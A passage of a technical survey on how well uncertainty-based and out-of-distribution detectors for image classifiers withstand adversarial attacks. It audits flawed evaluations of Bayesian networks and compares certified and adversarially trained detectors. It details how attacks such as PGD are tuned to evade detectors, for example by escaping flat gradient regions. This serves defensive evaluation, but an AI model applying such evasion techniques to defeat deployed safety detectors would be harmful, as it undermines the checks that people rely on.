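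The detector did force the attack to use larger perturbations. On MNIST, the average L2 perturbation rose from 2.05 to 3.68, which is close to visible. On CIFAR-10, it rose about fivefold, to 1.1, but was still invisible to people. Carlini and Wagner considered this the only one of the ten detectors they had not completely broken.

### Bayesian neural networks and how they approximate the posterior

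MC dropout is one of several ways to approximate the posterior of a Bayesian neural network, which is the distribution over weights that results from updating a prior distribution with the training data. Feng and colleagues tested four approximations:

- Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) draws weights from the posterior by simulating a particle that moves over a landscape, where low ground corresponds to probable weights. The samples approach the exact posterior as the simulation gets longer. In practice the method is limited to networks with a few hundred thousand weights.
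- Parameter-space variational inference (PSVI) gives every weight its own independent normal distribution and adjusts the means and variances to bring the result as close as possible to the posterior.
- MC dropout uses the distribution that results from switching units off at random.
- Function-space variational inference (FSVI) compares distributions over the functions that the network computes, not over its weights.

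The last three are variational methods, which fit a simpler distribution q to the posterior by minimising a KL divergence. Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, point out that this divergence heavily penalises q for giving probability to weights that are improbable under the posterior. As a result, q tends to cover only one cluster of good weights and to underestimate uncertainty. In the space of digit images, they found regions of nonsense images that a dropout network classified with confidence.

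### The claims under audit

Smith and Gal found signs that epistemic uncertainty could expose label attacks on photographs of cats and dogs. Mutual information detected BIM attacks with an AUROC of 0.728, compared with 0.071 for total entropy. They noted that white-box attacks on dropout still succeeded, and did not claim that it was a convincing defence.

Their paper also cautions that an attacker who drives total entropy to nearly zero drives mutual information there too, because mutual information is one part of total entropy and can never exceed it.

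In *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks*, Carbone, Wicker and colleagues (2020) proved that, for very wide networks and unlimited data, the loss gradients average to zero over the posterior, even though the gradient of each sampled network may be large. This leaves a gradient-based attack with no direction to follow. Their experiments seemed to confirm this for HMC and PSVI. Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues (2022) extended the work in *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* and added attacks that do not use gradients.

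An attacker also sees a zero average gradient under gradient masking, so a zero average gradient alone does not prove robustness. Feng and colleagues accept the theorem and dispute only the experiments, which used finite networks and finite data.

### Errors in the attack code

Feng and colleagues examined the public code for these papers and for a defence by Zhang and colleagues (2021), which adds a regularisation term to Bayesian training. They found several errors, most of which made attacks look weaker than they were.

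All the papers applied the softmax twice. Standard attack software takes logits as input and applies the softmax itself, but a Bayesian network usually outputs averaged probabilities. With ten classes, a second softmax turns a probability of 1 into 0.232 and a probability of 0 into 0.085. The attacker's loss can therefore rise only from 1.46 to 2.46, whereas ordinary cross-entropy has no upper limit.

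FGSM and PGD use only the sign of the gradient, so a smaller gradient does not weaken them unless it rounds to zero. With two classes, applying softmax a second time leaves the sign unchanged in exact arithmetic, because both losses rise whenever the probability of the true class falls. This error therefore probably mattered little in Smith and Gal's experiments on cats and dogs. With more classes, it can also change the direction of the attack. Feng and colleagues corrected the errors together, so their results do not show how much each one contributed.

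Carbone, Bortolussi and their colleagues also averaged the gradients of the separate networks' losses, when they should have averaged the predictions first and attacked the result. The following example has three sampled networks and two classes:

| Perturbation | Probability of true class in each network | Average loss | Average probability | Loss of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9, 0.9, 10⁻⁹ | 6.98 | 0.6 | 0.51 |
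| B | 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.92 | 0.4 | 0.92 |

Attacking the average of the networks' losses leads to A, which makes one network extremely wrong but leaves the combined prediction correct, while attacking the loss of the averaged prediction leads to B, which changes the predicted class. Carlini and Wagner also added up separate losses, but they capped each one, so pushing a single network further once it gave the wrong answer did not improve the attack's objective.

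Zhang and colleagues computed each gradient on one randomly drawn network, leaving out the rest of the posterior. An earlier audit by Zimmermann in 2019 found a similar weakness in tests of Adv-BNN, an adversarially trained Bayesian network. Adv-BNN's robustness fell substantially when the attack averaged gradients over several drawn networks.

Numerical problems also affected the experiments of Carbone and Bortolussi. Suppose one logit exceeds the others by 150. The other classes then have probabilities of about 10⁻⁶⁵, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero, so the gradient is also zero and PGD does not change the image. Feng and colleagues, who call this overflow (in this example it is underflow), fixed it by dividing the logits by 100 during the attack, which reduces a lead of 150 to 1.5. They then tested the perturbed images on the original network.

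Smith and Gal's code misapplied batch normalisation, which rescales each feature by its mean and standard deviation. During training, these come from the current batch of images. At test time they should be fixed, but the code kept computing them from the batch. Since it processed clean, noisy and attacked images separately, information about an image's group could leak into the detector's score. For example, suppose a feature has a standard deviation of 1 in every batch, and a mean of 0 in clean batches and 2 in attacked ones. An image with a feature value of 1 then gets a normalised value of 1 in a clean batch and −1 in an attacked one.

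The noisy images, which the detector was supposed to accept, were also faulty. The code clipped their pixel values to the range 0 to 1, although the images used a 0 to 255 scale. This made the noisy images nearly identical and gave them very low epistemic uncertainty, so they were easy to distinguish from attacked images. If the noisy images made up half of the images to be accepted and all had lower uncertainty than the attacked ones, an overall AUROC of 0.728 would correspond to 0.456 on clean images, which is worse than guessing.

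Correcting only the batch normalisation made the misleading result stronger. After Feng and colleagues corrected everything, the detector rejected clean images at least as readily as attacked ones, and epistemic uncertainty had no advantage over total uncertainty.

### Results after the corrections

Carbone and Bortolussi's groups reported that an HMC network kept 97.0% accuracy on MNIST under PGD. Feng and colleagues measured 2.19% with the corrected 40-step attack. For PSVI, accuracy fell from a reported 93.8% to 0.07%.

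The original HMC figures already looked suspicious because accuracy was higher under PGD (97.0%) than under FGSM (96.0%), although PGD is the stronger attack. The PGD figure was also higher than the 95.89% that Feng and colleagues measured on clean images.

Zhang and colleagues' defence had shown less robustness to begin with. At a budget of 0.16, its accuracy under 15-step PGD fell from 11.38% to 4.22% after the attack was corrected. Their original attack used a step size of 10,000 according to the audit's text, or 100,000 in the code it reproduces, so each step sent nearly every pixel to the edge of the budget and PGD could not make small adjustments. Feng and colleagues found two of the same errors in code for a certified defence by Wicker and colleagues (2021). Correcting them reduced an HMC network's accuracy under attack on Fashion-MNIST from 40% to about 6%.

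Feng and colleagues then trained their own networks with all four inference methods. Under PGD at the usual budgets, every Bayesian network had an accuracy below 7% and did not do meaningfully better than ordinary networks. At smaller budgets the results depended strongly on random seeds and training settings, but Bayesian networks still had no clear advantage.

They overstate one result, though, when they write that every method failed to detect label attacks and came close to the lowest possible score. But HMC on MNIST scored 60.16 under PGD+, an attack that first changes the label and then lowers the uncertainty. Random rejection would score about 50, so the detector still had some value.

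It is also unclear how well their HMC networks represent the exact posterior. The appendix describes a short simulation of 200 samples (half discarded), with 20 steps of size 0.001 per sample. With standard settings, a typical weight would move by only about 0.02 between samples. The appendix gives an accuracy of about 96% for this setup, while the main results list 99.26%. The experiments show that these networks are vulnerable, but networks sampled by a longer simulation could behave differently.

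### Perturbing only the OOD inputs

The audited claims concerned label attacks. Feng and colleagues also tested semantic shift, with an equal number of ID and OOD images. They perturbed only the OOD images, using 40 steps of PGD to lower the total uncertainty. (Ledda and colleagues had attacked OOD images against dropout networks in 2023.)

They measured selective accuracy, which is accuracy on the images that the detector has not rejected. Every OOD image counts as an error. Average selective accuracy is the area under the curve of selective accuracy against the share of images rejected, from 0% to 99%. Random rejection gives about 50.

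| ID and OOD data | Method | No attack | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, budget 0.3 | HMC | 83.92 | 61.02 | 47.16 |
| | MC dropout | 83.88 | 55.22 | 20.01 |
| | PSVI | 83.92 | 48.21 | 18.03 |
| | FSVI | 84.10 | 60.00 | 15.45 |
| CIFAR-10 and SVHN, budget 8/255 | MC dropout | 77.51 | 75.31 | 15.31 |
| | PSVI | 79.16 | 72.97 | 15.33 |
| | FSVI | 80.54 | 78.15 | 15.24 |

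These numbers need a scale. Suppose the classifier labels every ID image correctly and the detector rejects a share r of all images. The worst detector rejects the ID images first. While r is below 0.5, a share 0.5 − r of all images is still ID and correct, out of the 1 − r that remain, so accuracy is

(0.5 − r)/(1 − r).

Beyond r = 0.5, only OOD images remain and accuracy is zero. The area under this curve is 0.5 − 0.5 ln 2, or about 0.153. The best detector rejects the OOD images first, so its accuracy is 0.5/(1 − r) up to r = 0.5 and 1 afterwards. This gives an area of 0.5 + 0.5 ln 2, or about 0.847.

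The scale therefore runs from about 15.3 to 84.7. Feng and colleagues give 12.5 and 87.5 because they treat the curves as straight lines between r = 0 and r = 0.5. At r = 0.25, for instance, the worst detector's accuracy is 0.25/0.75, or 33%, but a straight line gives 25%. On their scale, a score of 15.3 looks like a small distance from complete failure. On the exact scale it is complete failure, with nearly every ID image rejected before any OOD image. (Scores can fall slightly below 15.3 because the classifiers also mislabel some ID images.)

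All three methods tested on CIFAR-10 reached this minimum, as did FSVI on MNIST, apart from a negligible difference. FSVI had the best score on both datasets without an attack, so good uncertainty estimates on clean data did not protect it. Testing only with FGSM on CIFAR-10 would have missed the problem, because this single-step attack lowered FSVI's score by only 2.4 points.

HMC scored 47.16, so it ranked MNIST and perturbed Fashion-MNIST images about as well as chance rather than in reverse. The detector is still useless at this budget. The lack of a reversal may reflect better uncertainty estimates, but the attack used only ten posterior samples per step, and Feng and colleagues did not try to make it as strong as possible. A longer attack with more samples might push the score lower.

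### Checks for any detector evaluation

Feng and colleagues list recommendations for testing Bayesian networks, and Carlini and Wagner give broader advice on testing defences. Together with the errors above, they suggest the following checks:

- Test the loss function on a known prediction. If the model gives the true class a probability of 0.5, cross-entropy should be 0.69. With ten classes, if the other half goes to a single wrong class, a double softmax gives 1.92.
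- Score the same image alone and in batches of clean, noisy and attacked images. Apart from deliberate randomness such as dropout, the score should not change. This requires fixed normalisation layers.
- Count how many inputs have a gradient of exactly zero at each step. If many do, rescale the logits during the attack or use a different loss.
- For a model with random weights, average the predictions before computing the loss. If the attack still fails, fix the random draws and attack the resulting deterministic networks.
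- Compare FGSM with PGD at several budgets. A detector that does better against more steps or a larger budget has exposed a weak search. For each input, keep the strongest perturbation found by any attack that stays within the budget.
- Increase the budget until the detector fails. If it never does, the attack is faulty, because an unlimited attacker can replace the image altogether.
- Attack the score that the detector actually uses, and try more than one loss. Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack would have left the dropout detector looking much safer than it was.
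- Inspect the control images and their pixel range. Faulty controls can inflate a detector's score even if the attack is correct.
- Report the share of attacked inputs caught when the detector rejects 1% of clean inputs, and use data more difficult than MNIST.

If PGD still fails after these checks, Feng and colleagues recommend AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks. Its usual version is designed to change the predicted label, so testing an OOD detector also requires attacks on the detector's score.

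Outsiders can carry out most of these checks only if the code is public. Carlini and Wagner had to rebuild seven of the ten detectors they studied because no code had been released. Feng and colleagues could not audit two 2021 papers that claimed robustness for Bayesian networks because the papers' code was not public either. The lack of a correction does not make those claims more credible than the ones that failed.

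### Replies and later tests

Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues published the journal version of their paper online in April 2024, the same year as the audit by Feng and colleagues. Its abstract still reports that Bayesian networks can combine high accuracy with robustness to both gradient-based and gradient-free attacks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. The audit found that the same group's earlier attacks had failed because of errors in the code, and the abstract is not evidence against it. A direct answer would need to show high accuracy under a corrected attack on the averaged prediction. Withstanding gradient-free attacks would not be enough, because a robust network has to withstand every attack within the budget.

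Another Bayesian detector, from *Detecting Adversarial Examples with Bayesian Neural Network* (Li, Hsieh and colleagues, 2021), has not had the same scrutiny. It compares the distribution of an image's hidden-layer outputs with that of training images from the predicted class. The paper reports reasonable performance even against white-box attacks designed for the detector. Feng and colleagues left the detector out of their audit because they considered it outside standard Bayesian inference.

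There are two reasons to test the detector further. First, Li and colleagues choose the layers that best separate natural images from known attacks, and the useful layers differ between PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack. An attacker might therefore find a perturbation that is hard to detect in the chosen layers. Second, they argue theoretically that random weights increase the difference between an image's outputs before and after a perturbation. But the detector doesn't receive the original image, so it can't measure this difference, and an attacker can look for a perturbation that makes the outputs resemble those of the wrong class.

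Some later work uses stronger tests. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025) tests its defences against PGD+, 50-step PGD and an attack that raises predictive entropy, but its image experiments use only MNIST. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (2025) develops attacks for Bayesian regression and neural networks, and repeats each experiment to account for randomness in the attack.

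Single-step tests are also still in use. *Bayesian Low-Rank LeArning (Bella)* (2024) claims improved robustness for a kind of Bayesian network that needs fewer computing resources, based on FGSM attacks on CIFAR-10. In Feng and colleagues' experiments on the same dataset, Bayesian networks kept between 26% and 44% accuracy under FGSM at 8/255, but only 4% to 5% under PGD.

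## Detectors trained or proved to resist attack

Some detectors have a certificate, a proof of robustness that covers every perturbation up to a set size, including those that no known attack would find. Others use adversarial training, which provides no proof but often gives better scores under known attacks.

### Confidence limited by density estimates

Meinke and Hein's CCU (Certified Certain Uncertainty, 2019) combines a classifier with two estimates of how densely images lie around x, one for ID images and one for outliers. Both estimates are mixtures of Gaussians. The probability of class y is

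p(y|x) = (p(y|x, in) · p(x|in) + (1/K) · p(x|out)) / (p(x|in) + p(x|out)),

where p(y|x, in) is the network's own softmax output. The result is a weighted average of the network's prediction and a uniform one. Suppose there are ten classes and the network is certain that an image shows a truck. If the two densities are equal, the confidence is 0.55. If the ID density is a hundredth of the outlier density, the confidence is 0.109, however certain the network is.

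An attacker therefore has to move the image to where the ratio of ID density to outlier density is higher. For Gaussian mixtures, a formula gives an upper bound b on this ratio within a given distance of the image, so the confidence there cannot exceed (b + 1/K)/(b + 1).

CCU measures that distance with a Mahalanobis metric, which magnifies directions in which the training images hardly vary. To cover an L∞ budget, the certified ellipsoid has to contain a cube of perturbations. With a budget of 0.01 on CIFAR-10, the corners of the cube lie at an L2 distance of 0.55 from its center. A perturbation of that length has a Mahalanobis length of 55 in a direction where the training images have a standard deviation of 0.01. *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* finds that the resulting guarantees are too loose to be useful. Even for uniform noise, the upper limit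 on CCU's confidence was above its highest confidence on any ID test image.

CCU resisted actual attacks on noise, with an AUROC of 1.000 for a CIFAR-10 model. On CIFAR-100 photographs, the same attacks lowered its AUROC from 0.930 to 0.233. CCU's Gaussian mixtures probably assign similar densities to photographs of known and unknown classes. The same problem is the main obstacle for Gaussian processes on raw pixels.

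### Interval bounds, layer by layer

GOOD (Guaranteed Out-Of-distribution Detection), which Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein introduced in 2020, uses interval bound propagation to bound the confidence of a ReLU network directly. The calculation starts with the range of each pixel value, from x − ε to x + ε, and works out the range of every unit in the next layer. A unit's upper limit combines positive weights with the inputs' upper limits and negative weights with their lower limits. The lower limit uses the reverse pairing. The same step repeats for each layer up to the logits.

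For example, if two pixels x₁ and x₂ have value 0.5 and the budget is 0.1, each can lie between 0.4 and 0.6. One unit computes a = max(0, x₁ − x₂), which lies between 0 and 0.2. Another computes b = max(0, x₁ + x₂), which lies between 0.8 and 1.2. If a and b are the logits of two classes, a − b is at most 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6.

The true maximum is −0.8. The first unit reaches 0.2 only at x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.4, where b is 1.0, not 0.8. Interval bounds are always valid, but they are often loose because they ignore that the units share inputs, and the looseness builds up over the layers. They are fast to compute because the calculation resembles an ordinary pass through the network.

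Let uₖₗ be the upper limit on the lead of class k's logit over class l's. The confidence in class k is then at most

1 / Σₗ exp(−uₖₗ),

where the term for l = k equals 1. With ten classes, the limit is 0.23 if no class can lead another by more than 1, and 0.94 if leads of 5 are possible.

### Training for tight bounds

On a normally trained network these limits are useless, so GOOD makes them part of the training loss. On ID images, it uses the ordinary cross-entropy. On outliers, it adds a multiple of

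log(1 + m²/2),

where m is the largest uₖₗ for any pair of classes. The logarithm is there because m can be enormous early in training. With m = 1,000, the loss is 13.1, while m²/2 alone would be 500,000 and would swamp the classification loss. When m is small, the loss is close to m²/2, so training can still refine the bounds.

Bitterwolf and colleagues gradually increase the perturbation budget and the weight of the outlier loss during training. On SVHN and CIFAR-10, using the full loss from the start would make the network give uniform predictions for every input, including ID images.

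The outliers are 50 million pictures from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of web images. Even after filtering, it contains images of CIFAR-10 classes, and a network cannot be confident about dogs while keeping its confidence low around an outlier that shows a dog. A variant called GOOD₈₀ applies the worst-case loss only to the 80% of outliers in each batch with the lowest loss. For the rest, it penalizes high confidence only on the unperturbed image. GOOD₁₀₀ applies the worst-case loss to all outliers.

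### How much the guarantees are worth

The guaranteed AUROC is a lower bound on the worst-case AUROC. It is computed by assigning each OOD image the upper limit on its confidence and ranking it against unperturbed ID images. The table compares GOOD with three kinds of training that offer no interval guarantee: normal training, outlier exposure, and ACET (adversarial confidence enhancing training). Hein and colleagues proposed ACET, which uses PGD to raise the network's confidence on outliers and then trains on the perturbed images. The perturbation budgets are 0.01 for CIFAR-10 (about 2.6 colour steps) and 0.03 for SVHN (about 7.7).

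| Training | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 as OOD, no attack | Attacked | Guaranteed | SVHN accuracy | CIFAR-10 as OOD, no attack | Attacked | Guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 90.1% | 0.843 | 0.130 | 0 | 95.5% | 0.952 | 0.111 | 0 |
| Outlier exposure | 90.7% | 0.924 | 0.110 | 0 | 95.5% | 1.000 | 0.625 | 0 |
| ACET | 89.3% | 0.907 | 0.745 | 0 | 96.0% | 1.000 | 0.995 | 0 |
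| GOOD₈₀ | 90.1% | 0.856 | 0.482 | 0.423 | 96.3% | 1.000 | 0.953 | 0.913 |
| GOOD₁₀₀ | 90.1% | 0.700 | 0.547 | 0.542 | 96.3% | 0.997 | 0.984 | 0.981 |

For a house-number classifier that has to detect photographs as out-of-distribution, the guarantee is close to ideal. No attack within a budget slightly smaller than usual can lower the AUROC below 0.981, and the classifier is more accurate than with normal training.

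On CIFAR-10 the guarantee is weak despite the much smaller attack budget. GOOD₁₀₀ has a guaranteed AUROC only just above 0.5, and its AUROC on clean images is well below that of a normal network. GOOD₈₀ keeps a good clean AUROC, but its guaranteed AUROC is below 0.5, which is worse than guessing. The guarantee therefore weakens clean detection rather than accuracy. Certified classifiers lose far more accuracy. Interval training against label attacks at 2/255 gave a CIFAR-10 accuracy of only 71.2%. This is probably because a certified classifier has to keep its decisions stable around ID images near the class boundaries, while GOOD only has to keep its output flat around images it does not need to classify.

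Interval bounds give no useful guarantee for a network trained without them, so ACET's guaranteed AUROC of 0 does not show that an attack can reverse its ranking. ACET's true worst-case AUROC on CIFAR-100 could be anywhere from 0 to 0.745, its value under attack, while that of GOOD₁₀₀ is known to be about 0.54. Someone who trusts the attacks to come close to the worst case would therefore choose ACET. Small differences between attacked and guaranteed values mean little, because the attacked values come from 1,000 images per dataset and the guaranteed ones from the whole test set.

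A GOOD network can also have a loose certificate. On MNIST with a budget of 0.3, GOOD₁₀₀ separated digits from handwritten letters with an AUROC of 0.990, although it was trained without letters. Attacks reduced this to 0.538, and the guaranteed minimum was 0.033, barely above zero.

All of these results concern perturbed OOD images. GOOD has no guarantee against an attacker who makes an ID image look OOD.

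### Flat regions and the attack on GOOD

GOOD networks often give constant confidence in a region around an OOD image. If every unit in some layer receives a negative input, ReLU sets the whole layer to zero, and the logits no longer depend on the image. The gradient is then zero, so PGD does not move. The attack budget may extend beyond this region to images with high confidence, but PGD cannot find them.

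Bitterwolf and colleagues noticed that on MNIST their attack often got stuck at the start, because a random perturbation of up to 0.3 per pixel landed directly in a flat region. They changed the attack in several ways:

- They started the main attack, Auto-PGD with 500 steps and five restarts, within 0.01 of the original image.
- They added another PGD attack that starts from a version with as much contrast as the budget allows. It sets pixels above 0.7 to 1 and lowers the others by 0.3, or to 0 if they would become negative. Such images were more likely to have a usable gradient.
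- This second attack undoes any step that fails to raise the confidence and halves the step size, so that it does not walk into a flat region. After a successful step, it makes the next one 10% larger.
- They also started from the best perturbations found for all the other models.

For each image, Bitterwolf and colleagues kept the highest confidence that any attack reached. Without the transferred starting points, CEDA, which trains for low confidence on unperturbed outliers, would have looked much more robust. They warn that some of their AUROCs under attack may still be too high. Other detectors trained for uniform outputs on outliers may have similar flat regions, so an attack with one random start is a weak test of them.

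### A separate certified detector

GOOD asks a single network to classify well and to have tight interval bounds. Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free*, give these jobs to two networks. A binary network trained with interval bounds estimates the probability q(x) that an input is ID. An ordinary classifier trained with outlier exposure gives class probabilities c(y|x). The combined prediction is

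p(y|x) = q(x) · c(y|x) + (1 − q(x))/K.

This has the same form as CCU but uses a trained network instead of density estimates. If q cannot exceed 0.2 anywhere within the attack budget, then with ten classes the confidence is at most 0.2 + 0.8/10 = 0.28, even if the attacker makes the classifier certain. The classifier itself needs no interval bounds, so it can use a standard architecture and keep nearly all of its performance on clean inputs.

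The design also restricts the signs of the weights in the binary network's last layer, so that q tends to zero far from the data. GOOD networks lack this kind of guarantee. The certificate still covers only one direction of attack, so an attacker can make the detector reject an ID image by lowering q.

### Training against both directions of attack

Chen and colleagues gave up on proofs and trained a network against perturbations of both ID images and outliers. Their method, ALOE, minimises

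cross-entropy on the worst perturbation of each ID image + 0.5 · distance from a uniform prediction on the worst perturbation of each outlier.

The distance in the second term is the cross-entropy between the prediction and the uniform distribution, and PGD searches for the worst perturbation in both terms. To see which part of the method helps, they also trained one network on perturbed ID images alone and another on perturbed ID images with unperturbed outliers. The table gives AUROCs without an attack and under the two-sided attack they used on existing detectors.

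| Training | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, 1/255 | CIFAR-10, 4/255 | CIFAR-100, no attack | CIFAR-100, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.916 | 0.103 | 0.001 | 0.719 | 0.024 |
| Outlier exposure | 0.985 | 0.251 | 0.015 | 0.877 | 0.029 |
| Perturbed ID images only | 0.872 | 0.667 | 0.480 | 0.718 | 0.413 |
| Perturbed ID images, clean outliers | 0.978 | 0.784 | 0.592 | 0.846 | 0.538 |
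| ALOE | 0.983 | 0.913 | 0.755 | 0.837 | 0.612 |

Perturbing the ID images gives the largest single gain, and perturbing the outliers as well adds a good deal more. Accuracy on clean data falls slightly on CIFAR-10, from 94.1% to 93.9%, and more on CIFAR-100, from 75.3% to 71.6%.

ALOE is less usable than its AUROCs suggest. With a threshold that accepts 95% of perturbed CIFAR-10 images, it misses 54% of OOD images at a perturbation budget of 1/255 and 83% at 4/255. On CIFAR-100, it misses 92% at 1/255.

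Chen and colleagues report an improvement of up to 58.4 percentage points for ALOE combined with ODIN. Adding ODIN raises the AUROC at 1/255 from 0.913 to 0.927, but the attack was not designed for ODIN, so 0.913 is the more reliable figure.

ALOE's AUROC on CIFAR-10 is also suspicious because it was higher at a budget of 4/255 (0.755) than at 3/255 (0.735). Either the group trained a new network for each budget, or the attack at 4/255 missed stronger perturbations that it was allowed to use. Every result comes from a single training run.

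### Choosing which outliers to train on

Most pictures in a large web collection look nothing like the ID images, and a detector soon learns to reject them. Chen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *ATOM*, argue that further training on such easy outliers does little to improve the detector's boundary. ATOM (adversarial training with informative outlier mining) therefore selects new outliers at every epoch:

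1. It draws 400,000 images at random from the collection and scores them with the current network, which has an additional output class for OOD inputs.
2. It sorts them from hardest to easiest, where the hardest are those with the lowest OOD probability.
3. It skips a share q of the sorted list and trains on the next 100,000.

Skipping the images at the very top of the list matters because they may belong to ID classes. The group chose q using a separate set of outliers, settling on 0.125 for CIFAR-10 and 0.5 for CIFAR-100. During training, PGD perturbs half of the outliers in each batch by up to 8/255.

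The test attack perturbs only the OOD images. It takes 40 PGD steps with the same budget to lower the probability of the OOD class, which is ATOM's score. The table gives the percentage of OOD images missed when the detector accepts 95% of ID images, averaged over six OOD datasets, and the AUROC under attack.

| Training | CIFAR-10, missed, no attack | CIFAR-10, missed, attacked | CIFAR-10, AUROC, attacked | CIFAR-100, missed, no attack | CIFAR-100, missed, attacked | CIFAR-100, AUROC, attacked |
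|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 3.7 | 99.9 | 0.003 | 49.2 | 100.0 | 0.009 |
| ACET | 12.3 | 74.5 | 0.781 | 50.9 | 76.3 | 0.595 |
| Perturbed outliers, chosen at random | 2.7 | 44.3 | 0.686 | 51.5 | 70.3 | 0.588 |
| Mined outliers, not perturbed | 1.9 | 99.9 | 0.012 | 36.9 | 100.0 | 0.008 |
| ATOM | 1.7 | 20.6 | 0.889 | 32.3 | 38.7 | 0.880 |

Mining alone gives no protection, but adding it to perturbations protects much more than perturbations alone. ATOM also does better than outlier exposure on clean images, so robustness does not worsen clean detection here. Training takes about 21 hours, compared with 2.5 for a normal network.

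It is less clear that hard outliers make ATOM robust. The group also tried q = 0.75, which selects the easiest quarter of the list. On CIFAR-10, this network missed 21.9% of attacked images, close to ATOM's 20.6%, and had a higher AUROC, 0.934. It also did far better than the network trained on random outliers, which should have been harder on average. On CIFAR-100 and SVHN, the easiest quarter did worse than the chosen setting, as expected if hard outliers improve robustness. The CIFAR-10 result may be chance, since each setting had only one training run, but it does not support that explanation.

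Chen and colleagues also prove that mining can help, in a simplified model where ID data follow a Gaussian distribution in d dimensions and the detector is a sphere. The parameter γ measures the margin between ID and OOD data. A robust detector needs about d/γ² ID examples without outliers and about d/γ⁴ with mined outliers. For d = 3,072 and γ = d^(1/8), the number of ID examples falls from about 413 to 55, ignoring constants and logarithms.

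However, the number of outliers needed in the general version of the theorem grows at least like exp(γ⁴), which is about 10²⁴ in the same example. Far fewer are enough if the informative outliers are spread evenly around the ID data. The theorem therefore shows that outliers can replace ID data, but gives little indication of whether a web collection is large enough.

ATOM's resistance to other kinds of change also varies. For each OOD image, the group made 75 versions with noise, blur, weather effects and digital distortions, and kept the version that the detector scored as most ID-like. ATOM missed 25% of the kept images on CIFAR-10 and 93% on CIFAR-100. Outlier exposure missed 56% on CIFAR-10 and almost 100% on CIFAR-100.

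The ID images in ATOM's training are all clean, so it doesn't learn to accept perturbed ones, and training gives it no defence against an attacker who raises the OOD probability of an ID image. Azizmalayeri and colleagues (2022) tested published defences against this kind of attack in *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* They used PGD on both ID and OOD inputs, at budgets up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10, and report that almost all of the defences did worse than random detection. ALOE's results at 4/255 and ATOM's at 8/255 are therefore best treated as historical results and as upper limits on those detectors' performance.

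### Detectors from 2025 and 2026

*Sharpness-aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2025) presents a method that aims to accept perturbed ID images while rejecting OOD images. Many detectors that rely on the geometry of a network's features reject both. According to the paper, adversarial training produces a rugged loss surface, on which small changes in the weights cause large changes in the loss, and this harms the features used to compute the detector's score. The method smooths that surface during training and adds random jitter to the training perturbations to prepare the network for attacks it has not seen. The paper reports better detection than earlier defences with CIFAR-100 as ID data and six OOD datasets.

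A variety of attacks is useful but cannot replace an attack on the geometric score itself, which is what defeated the Mahalanobis detector.

Stoica and colleagues tested their smoothing detector, ROSS, on both perturbed ID images and perturbed OOD images. Its AUROC at 8/255 is 0.59, much lower than the 0.889 that ATOM reaches on perturbed OOD images with the same budget and ID data. But ATOM uses different networks and trains on a very large collection of outliers, and the comparison doesn't include its score for perturbed ID images.

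The adaptive attack on ROSS was weak, so a stronger one may push its AUROC below 0.59. Median smoothing can provide certificates, but the 0.59 was measured under attack and is not certified. An AUROC of 0.59 would also be too low for a working detector, because it means that a perturbed OOD image scores as more in-distribution than a clean ID image 41% of the time.

### Does ordinary adversarial training protect uncertainty?

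ALOE and ATOM train on outliers specifically for detection. Training networks only to resist label attacks would be simpler, if it also made their uncertainty robust. Ledda and colleagues argued in 2024 that it does, and that no special defence is necessary. However, the adversarially trained ensembles of Zeng and colleagues had partly failed in 2022.

The two groups did not measure the same thing:

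| | Zeng and colleagues | Ledda and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Ensembles | Single networks |
| Attack | One step | 150 steps |
| Measure | Share of OOD images with confidence below 0.9 | Range of entropy an attacker can reach; AUROC for six networks |
| Perturbed images | OOD | ID for the range of entropy, OOD for the AUROC |
| OOD data | SVHN and letters | CIFAR-100 classes and MNIST digits |

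Ledda and colleagues base their general claim mostly on the range of entropy, which they call the uncertainty span. They reason that every attack on uncertainty has to raise or lower entropy, so a network with a small span resists them all. But they measure the span on ID images alone, and a detector has to tell ID images from OOD images. A network that gives every image nearly the same entropy has a small span but is useless as a detector.

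Their own figures show that a small average span is no guide to how well a network separates unknown classes under attack. Among the six networks that they also tested on OOD images, the one with the smallest span (0.35) had the lowest AUROC on perturbed MNIST digits (0.541), and the one with the largest span (0.92) had the highest (0.914). Ranking all six from smallest to largest span almost exactly ranks them from lowest to highest AUROC. On perturbed CIFAR-100 images, the network with the largest span did by far the worst, and the other five were too similar to rank.

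The OOD results are closer to what Zeng and colleagues measured, and they also show partial failure at a fixed threshold. With 95% of CIFAR-10 images accepted, five of the six networks missed 51% to 60% of unperturbed CIFAR-100 images and 69% to 78% of those perturbed by 8/255. The sixth missed 70% of the unperturbed images and 100% of the perturbed ones. Ledda and colleagues describe this as deterioration without a complete break, which is fair for the first five networks. That description compares them with undefended models and does not mean the detectors work.

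Adversarially trained networks resist attack partly because their confidence is low to begin with, so an attacker has to raise it further. After an attack that raises confidence on ID images, only five of the 15 CIFAR-10 networks were over-confident on average, which fits the theory that adversarial training makes networks under-confident. Low confidence also makes ID and OOD images harder to tell apart before any attack, which may be why five of these networks struggled to separate MNIST digits from photographs.

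Chen and colleagues' experiments with ALOE give the most direct evidence that ordinary adversarial training helps, because they trained the same architecture with and without perturbed ID images. With both ID and OOD images attacked at a perturbation size of 1/255, adversarial training raised the AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 0.103 to 0.667. At 4/255 it raised the AUROC from 0.001 to 0.480, which is still no better than guessing. For Dirichlet-based models, training on label attacks barely helped.

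The results for Zeng's ensembles and the 2024 networks are thus more similar than their descriptions suggest. In both, adversarial training makes uncertainty harder to attack, but the attack still does serious damage. It is unknown how well the ensembles would withstand the 150-step attack.

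## Attackers with limited access, systems in use, and consequences for safety monitoring

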